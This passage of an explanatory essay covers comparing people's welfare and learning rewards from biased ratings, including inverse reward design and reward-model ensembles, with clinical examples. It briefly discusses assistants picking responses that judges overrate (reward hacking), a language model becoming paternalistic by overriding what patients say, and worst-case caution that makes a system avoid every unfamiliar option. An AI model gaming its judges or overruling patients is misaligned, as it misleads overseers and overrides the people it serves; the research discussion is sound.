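The main difficulty is that people's extended preferences differ. Harsanyi thought that they would agree if the descriptions of lives were complete. For example, genes and upbringing cause someone to prefer adventure to quiet study, and Harsanyi expected everyone to rank the two lives alike once the descriptions included those causes. Broome (1998) objects in *Extended preferences* that this argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects.

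Greaves and Lederman illustrate the mistake with Olga, who values understanding, and Neil, who values a high salary. Olga can know exactly how a banker comes to love money and still prefer an academic's life to a banker's, even when the description of each life includes the person's tastes and upbringing. Her own upbringing still shapes her preference between the two lives. Neil can prefer the banker's life for the same reason.

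Olga may even think so little of bankers' values that she wants them to be frustrated if she ever comes to hold them. She would then rather be an academic who longs to be a banker than a banker who is glad to be one. If preferences like hers help determine how well bankers' lives go, the theory that people do well by getting what they want can end up contradicting its own central claim. A defender could require everyone to accept each person's ranking of that person's own possible lives, and compare different people only where nobody disagrees. But then a single person who thought education was harmful could prevent the theory from ranking an educated life above an otherwise identical uneducated one. The defender could instead say that fully informed, rational people would all agree because they would know which lives were better. But this is circular, because the theory is supposed to use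 such people's preferences to explain which lives are better.

Other theories of welfare offer more to compare than preferences. A hedonist can try to compare Ben's pain with Carla's, and an objective list theorist can compare their health and friendships. A value learner trained only on choices has only the same evidence as the preference theorist, so its developer must make a further assumption before adding people's scores together.

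### Matching two points

Villiger also notes, following Yoaav Isaacs, that learning an experience gave someone else a utility of 30 is useless by itself, because the number has no meaning on anybody else's scale. The number becomes useful once we can match two points on that person's scale to two points on our own.

Suppose a stroke survivor puts severe pain at 10, ordinary comfort at 50 and life after the stroke at 30. A new patient puts severe pain at −20 and ordinary comfort at 60. If severe pain is equally bad for both, and ordinary comfort equally good, then the survivor's 40 points between them cover the same distance as the patient's 80. Each of the survivor's points is worth two of the patient's, and life after the stroke translates to

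−20 + 2 × (30 − 10) = 20

This translation shows how good the survivor's life is on the patient's scale, but not whether the patient's own life would go equally well. With only one matched point, the doctor could not translate the 30, because the doctor would not know how large a step on the survivor's scale was compared with one on the patient's.

Severe pain is the most promising candidate for a matching point because human bodies are broadly alike, but it still gives some support to Villiger's doubt that such points exist. The same injury can hurt one person more than another, and someone who has never been in severe pain may put it in the wrong place on their scale. If the patient would rate the survivor's "severe pain" at −60, the translated value falls from 20 to 0. Ordinary comfort is even less reliable as a matching point, since a person with arthritis may count a fairly painful day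 as comfortable.

Death seems to be a better fixed point because nobody feels anything when dead, so if hedonism is true, being dead has a value of zero for everyone. A scale also needs a second point to set the size of its unit, and the time trade-off uses a year of full health. But such a year may be worth much more to someone with close friends than to someone who is lonely. Counting both years as 1 may be a fair way to distribute treatment, but it assumes that they are equally valuable without showing that they are.

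Another method scores each person's best possible outcome as 1 and their worst as 0. According to *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a summary of an argument by Daniel Hausman, this is the only correct way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, provided that utilities have an upper and a lower limit. However, the method treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for everyone, even if one person feels everything more strongly. It also relies on the outcomes people are least likely to have experienced, so misjudging the worst one would distort all of a person's other scores.

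Shared reference points can therefore give a rough translation if people are similar in the relevant way. Their choices cannot confirm this similarity, so the method relies on much the same assumption as Harsanyi's.

### Do people use rating scales alike?

Life-satisfaction surveys give everyone the same numerical scale, but comparing the answers could still be misleading for two reasons. The steps on a person's scale may be unequal, so that going from 8 to 9 is a bigger improvement than going from 5 to 6. Different people may also use the same number for different levels of satisfaction.

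In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found in experiments that many people used response scales with equal or nearly equal steps between points, and that very uneven scales were rare. They then reproduced about 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being and tested how unequal steps would affect them. About a quarter of the results could change direction under some plausible spacing. The share rose to about 60% when they allowed any spacing that kept the numbers in order.

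The directions of the effects of unemployment and income were fairly secure, but their relative sizes were less so. The amount of income needed to make up for unemployment could vary substantially even with plausible spacing. Similarly, the clinic's ratings might reliably show that evening sessions and the specialist both help, without showing which helps more.

Even if the steps on each person's scale are equal, Carla's could be three times the size of Ben's, so the two would not share a common scale. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* by adding calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people answer such a question differently, they are probably using the scale differently. Among about 3,350 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences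 in scale use, which were related to demographic characteristics.

Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers. The "shifter" is where the person centres their answers, and the "stretcher" is how far they spread them out. Together, these numbers allow answers to be converted from one person's scale to another's, as two matched points would. If Ben's answers to the calibration questions run from 2 to 8 and Carla's run from 4 to 6, one point on her scale corresponds to three on his.

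If habits of answering vary with demographic characteristics, averaging many answers would not remove the differences, and a developer comparing two groups' average ratings could mistake them for differences in welfare. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that individual differences in their experiments were mostly unrelated to people's other characteristics. This eases the worry about unequal steps, but not the worry about where people centre their answers.

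Calibration improves on taking ratings at face value, but it still assumes that people rate their private feelings the same way they answer questions with an objective answer. Ben and Carla could give the same answer to every calibration question and still differ in how strongly they feel pain.

A correction can also go out of date. *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical person who rates their life at 8 out of 10 until an experience shows them how much better life could be. On a scale that included this new possibility, their old life might be 8 out of 50, even though it hasn't got worse. Illness may change patients' scales too, so a developer should repeat the calibration questions after a major change.

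### Decisions that need no exact scale

Without a common scale, an AI system can still rank treatments for Ben alone and use gambles to estimate how much more one improvement matters to him than another. It can also recommend a policy that is better for everyone without comparing their gains. For example, if Ben and Carla both prefer either improvement to none, the clinic should not leave the money unspent.

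Even when people disagree, a rough comparison may be enough to choose an option. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) proposes a mathematical model in which some comparisons between people have an answer and others do not. In the clinic example, suppose the system must multiply Carla's original figures by *k* to put them on Ben's scale. The total is then 10 + 2*k* for evening sessions and 4 + 6*k* for the specialist, and the two are equal when *k* is 1.5. If the evidence puts *k* between 0.5 and 1.2, evening sessions produce the higher total. If it puts *k* between 1 and 2, the clinic needs better evidence or a different reason for choosing.

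Some differences are so large that almost any reasonable scale gives the same answer. Greaves and Lederman give the example of a man who donates $5 to buy a mosquito net for a child in a region with malaria. Even without knowing the exact ratio, we can see that he loses much less than the child can expect to gain.

Ranking a person's states becomes harder when their values change. Greaves and Lederman suggest that a preference theorist could treat someone whose preferences change fundamentally as two separate individuals, one before the change and one after. Anna's rating of 2 by her old values and her rating of 6 by her new ones might then be on different scales, and her doctor would have to match the scales before averaging the ratings. This may be easier than matching two strangers' scales, because Anna may remember pains and pleasures that she rated before the stroke and can rate again.

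## Learning methods that allow for these errors

Putting two people's ratings on one scale does not help if both have misjudged the state they are rating. A developer who suspects this can correct the ratings or collect ratings from people who have been in the state. The developer can also have the system keep several possible reward functions and act cautiously, or have it ask before it acts.

### Working backwards from a biased rating

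A developer who knows how raters go wrong can run the mistake in reverse. In the projection-bias formula, a comfortable person's prediction is a mixture of a pain's true value and the value it seems to have from outside. Rearranging it gives

true value = (rating − α × value from outside) / (1 − α)

In the earlier example, raters put a pain at −6, it looked like −2 from outside, and α was 0.5. The formula gives (−6 + 1) / 0.5 = −10, the true value. If the developer had estimated α at 0.3, the result would have been about −7.7. That is closer to the truth than −6, but a patient choosing between the pain and a loss worth −8 would still be wrongly advised to accept the pain.

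The correction is least reliable for the states that outsiders understand least. If the true α were 0.9, raters would put the same pain at −2.8. A developer who assumed 0.85 would recover −7.3, and one who assumed 0.95 would recover −18.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that looks for mistakes in people's choices. It compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs and planning habits, using Bayes' rule to find those that make the observed choices likely. One of the habits is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by *d* days might count for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Someone who discounts like this prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On day 30, they take the $100 because the $110, still a day away, counts for only $55.

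In one test, a simulated agent ate at a doughnut shop in two episodes out of three. In the other, it took a long route to a vegetarian café that kept it away from the doughnuts. A learner that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, since the detour made sense for someone who expected to give in. A learner that ignored temptation would infer a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% also judged that the agent preferred the café. With so few people, that is hard to distinguish from an even split, and even clear agreement with human judgments would not prove the inference right.

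The learner can also consider false beliefs. Perhaps the agent took the long route because it wanted noodles and didn't know that the noodle shop had closed. Similarly, a healthy man might refuse dialysis because he thinks nobody on it can hold a job. But the developer has to supply the list of possible mistakes, because the learner cannot separate values from errors using behaviour alone. Evans and colleagues' list does not include misjudging what a state feels like.

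### When the model of the rater is wrong

Assuming the wrong kind of error can reduce a learner's accuracy more than the errors themselves do. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that were given the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with learners that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than differences in the type of irrationality did. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward because they cannot see a larger one. The noisy-rational learner infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. A healthy person who pictures only the first week of dialysis could mislead a learner in the same way.

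In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out mathematically which errors the standard models of human choice tolerate. A learner that assumes noisy rationality but gets β wrong still ranks a person's possible plans correctly. The sizes of its scores may be wrong, however, which matters for comparing people. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of the effects of actions.

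Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), proves that even a tiny error in the discount rate can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose a learner assumes that each day's delay reduces a reward's value by 1%. Gaining 990 points today and losing 1,000 tomorrow is then worth zero, so adding this pair to the reward function changes none of the learner's predictions. But if a day's delay really reduces value by 2%, the pair is worth 10 points, and a system using that reward function would pursue points the person doesn't value. A larger pair would cause a larger error.

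These proofs show that such errors are possible, but not that they are common. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find a similar worst case but argue that it depends on contrived behaviour. They prove that, under a condition many ordinary biases seem to satisfy, the squared error in the learned reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, who often crashed because they failed to allow for gravity. As the researchers' model of the players became more accurate, so did the reward function it produced, with no sudden failures.

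This is encouraging for a developer who has the right kind of data and an imperfect estimate of α. But Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model of the person would lead to a single reward function, and their tests had only one number to learn, such as the position of the landing pad. When the training data never vary in severe thirst, many reward functions fit equally well, even with a perfect model of the raters.

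### Giving suspect ratings less weight

A developer who cannot correct a rating might reduce its influence instead. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model read each comparison and estimate the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflected a cognitive bias. They then gave each comparison its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *D*)))

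Here *t* is a threshold and *k* sets how sharply β falls around it. If *t* is 0.5 and *k* is 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke biased answers, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. Training with a fixed β reduced this to about 2%, while the varying β raised it to 67.6%.

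The improvement depended on whether the judging model could detect the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias it detected with more than 85% accuracy, performance was over 80 percentage points better than with a fixed β. For the four kinds it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the difference was at most one point.

Misjudged pain would probably be hard to detect. The researchers already knew the answers to the test questions and used some of them to calibrate the judge and set the threshold. A comfortable rater who puts a pain at −6 makes no visible reasoning error, and a language model that learned about the pain from comfortable people's writing may misjudge it in the same way. Even if the judge flagged every comfortable rater, reducing all their weights equally would leave the pain ranked above the loss, so the method works only if some better ratings remain.

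Removing inconsistent raters can also change the results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in two datasets of human feedback, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. But consistency is a poor guide to accuracy about unfamiliar states. A comfortable rater might rate a pain at −6 every time, while a patient who has that pain rates it −9 in the morning and −11 at night. Filtering out the patient for inconsistency would remove the better evidence.

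### Keeping several reward functions

A system can also act cautiously without knowing which rating is wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function that rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for choosing dirt paths over grass. Alice never considers lava, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive straight through lava.

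Inverse reward design treats what Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she probably wrote something that works well in the setting she had in mind:

P(written reward, given true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. There was no lava in training, so every possible penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore keeps all these penalties as candidates. It then scores each path using the candidate that gives it the lowest score, and takes the path that scores highest.

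In simulations where lava covered 5% of the map, this kept the robot off the lava much better than following Alice's function literally. It also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. Every method did worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes classified lava as the target. Similarly, a system that classifies an unfamiliar kind of exhaustion as "tiredness" could lose the evidence that it is unfamiliar.

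The earlier thirst example is similar to the lava example. Two reward models fitted all the data, but one scored a condition with three hours of severe thirst at −2 and the other scored it at −8. Both scored four hours of exhaustion at −4. A system that plans for the worst case would choose the exhaustion. This leaves the patient 4 points better off if the thirst is really worth −8, but 2 points worse off if it is worth −2.

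Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot this cautious would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. An assistant built the same way could advise against any new experience that might go badly, including parenthood.

A cautious robot also needs a reference point for comparing the candidates. In one version, the researchers gave the robot's starting position the same value under every candidate, which makes the robot tend to stay there when the candidates disagree. Staying still is usually safe for a robot on a lawn, but a patient with failing kidneys could die from avoiding every unfamiliar treatment.

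Later methods made it practical to keep many candidate reward functions. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to pick out useful features of Atari games, then varied only the weights in its last layer. A laptop could generate 100,000 candidates this way in five minutes. From these, they could calculate a score that a given plan would beat with, say, 95% probability. However, all the candidates use the same features, so if the network had not learned to distinguish thirst from tiredness, none of them could.

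Developers can instead train several reward models separately and combine their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of doing this are special cases or approximations of one formula:

cautious score = −*c* × log(average of exp(−*r*/*c*))

Here *r* is each model's score, and a smaller *c* means more caution. Suppose eight models score a treatment at 5 and two score it at −5. The formula's result approaches the average, 3, as *c* grows very large, and the lowest score, −5, as *c* approaches zero. When *c* is 2, the result is −1.8. Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which matches the formula exactly if the scores follow a bell curve. The paper is theoretical, and its authors note that the result is only as good as the models' estimate of their own uncertainty.

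### When every model makes the same mistake

These methods become cautious when the candidates disagree, so they do not protect against an error that all the candidates share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores of a group of AI judges cannot reveal such an error by themselves. Their proof adds some amount to the true quality of each response and subtracts the same amount from every judge's error, which leaves the scores unchanged.

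The same reasoning applies to human raters. If all of them underestimate a pain, reward models trained on their ratings will give similar but wrong estimates.

Adding judges helps little when their errors are correlated. If *J* judges make errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between the errors is ρ, the judges are worth

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent judges, and a thousand are worth 2.0. Searching for high scores makes the problem worse. The more responses an assistant generates before picking the one with the highest score, the more likely it is to pick one that the judges overrate.

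Afrin and Shihab conclude that a developer needs evidence from outside the group. They suggest two measures, preferably produced in different ways, whose errors are independent, because random errors in a single measure look the same as an error that all the judges share. For a painful condition, the two might be patients' reports and a record of what the pain stops them from doing.

### Ratings from people in the state

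Experiencers can supply this outside evidence, and a developer may not need many of them. Suppose the average from comfortable raters could be wrong by about 4 points in either direction, however many raters there are. One patient's rating typically differs from the average patient's by 3 points. To make the expected squared error as small as possible, the developer should give that one patient a weight of

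4² / (4² + 3²) = 64%

With 25 patients, the average of their reports should get 98% of the weight. This assumes that the reports are right on average, but memory and the words available to patients can distort them.

Developers can also use patients' ratings to correct ratings of states that no patient has rated. Suppose patients rate two pains at −10 and −4, while comfortable raters put them at −6 and −3. The patients' ratings differ by 6 points and the raters' by 3, so α is 0.5. The formula implies that both pains look like −2 from outside. If raters put a third pain at −5, the developer can estimate its true value as (−5 + 1) / 0.5 = −8.

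This works only if α and the outside value are the same for all three pains. That is plausible for three kinds of joint pain, but not for joint pain, depression and a colostomy, which outsiders misjudge in different directions. A developer would need people who have experienced conditions from each group of similar conditions.

The developer could induce mild states in raters and have them judge thirst after eating salty snacks, or cold while holding a hand in cold water. Causing severe suffering would be unethical, but patients already in pain could agree to give brief ratings, provided that collecting them doesn't delay treatment. The developer should ask these patients how bad the pain is now and leave comparisons with distant benefits for a calmer time, since intense pain can crowd out a person's other concerns.

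### Asking first and trying things out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to fixing badly specified rewards. A system can calculate whether a question is worth asking.

Suppose a new drug causes a kind of exhaustion that a patient has never felt. There is a 60% chance that a year of it would be worth −4 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −14. Without the drug she will have symptoms she knows well, worth −9. The drug's average value is

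0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × (−14) = −8

A system that acts on its best guess therefore recommends the drug. It could first ask earlier patients who resemble her. Their answers correctly predict 80% of the time whether her exhaustion will be mild or severe. If they predict mild exhaustion, she takes the drug, and otherwise she keeps her familiar symptoms. Or she could try the drug for a tenth of the year, about five weeks, and stop if the exhaustion is severe.

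| Approach | Average value of the year |
|---|---|
| Take the drug all year | −8 |
| Ask earlier patients, then decide | −7 |
| Try the drug for five weeks, then decide | −6.2 |
| Know the answer in advance | −6 |

Asking is worth 1 point here, so the system should ask unless the delay and trouble outweigh that gain. If her familiar symptoms were worth −20, the drug would be better in either case, and the system would gain nothing by asking.

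The calculation fails when the system is wrongly confident. Suppose it has learned from comfortable raters and puts the chance of severe exhaustion at 5% when it is really 40%. Even if earlier patients predicted severe exhaustion, the system would raise its estimate to only 17% and still recommend the drug, so it would calculate that asking has no value. A safer rule would be to ask whenever the training data contain no ratings from people who have been in the state, however confident the system is.

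The trial protects the patient even from this mistake. The overconfident system recommends the drug, but she finds the exhaustion unbearable and stops after five weeks. Her year still averages −6.2, because she decides whether to stop based on what she feels, not on what the system predicted.

A short trial can also mislead. The first five weeks of dialysis or of life with a colostomy may be much worse than the following years, and a patient who judged by them might give up a treatment she would have adapted to. Reports from patients who have had the treatment longer would help her decide how long to wait. Other choices don't allow a trial. Having a child can't be undone after five weeks, and some experiences change people so much that they no longer want to go back.

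The person affected can make the final choice even when a trial is impossible. Brown and colleagues mention robot-learning systems that return control to a human when the robot's action would probably differ greatly from the human's. A medical assistant could similarly leave the decision to the patient when its candidate reward functions give conflicting results, or when it has no ratings from people who have experienced the state in question. The patient may also misjudge a state she hasn't experienced, so the assistant should show her what earlier patients reported and how much their reports differed.

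Horter and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may become paternalistic if it decides what people really prefer despite what they say. Leaving the choice to the patient also limits this danger. Correcting the ratings of comfortable strangers does not wrong them, because the pain is not theirs, but it would be much harder to justify overruling a patient's own decision because a formula puts her α at 0.5.
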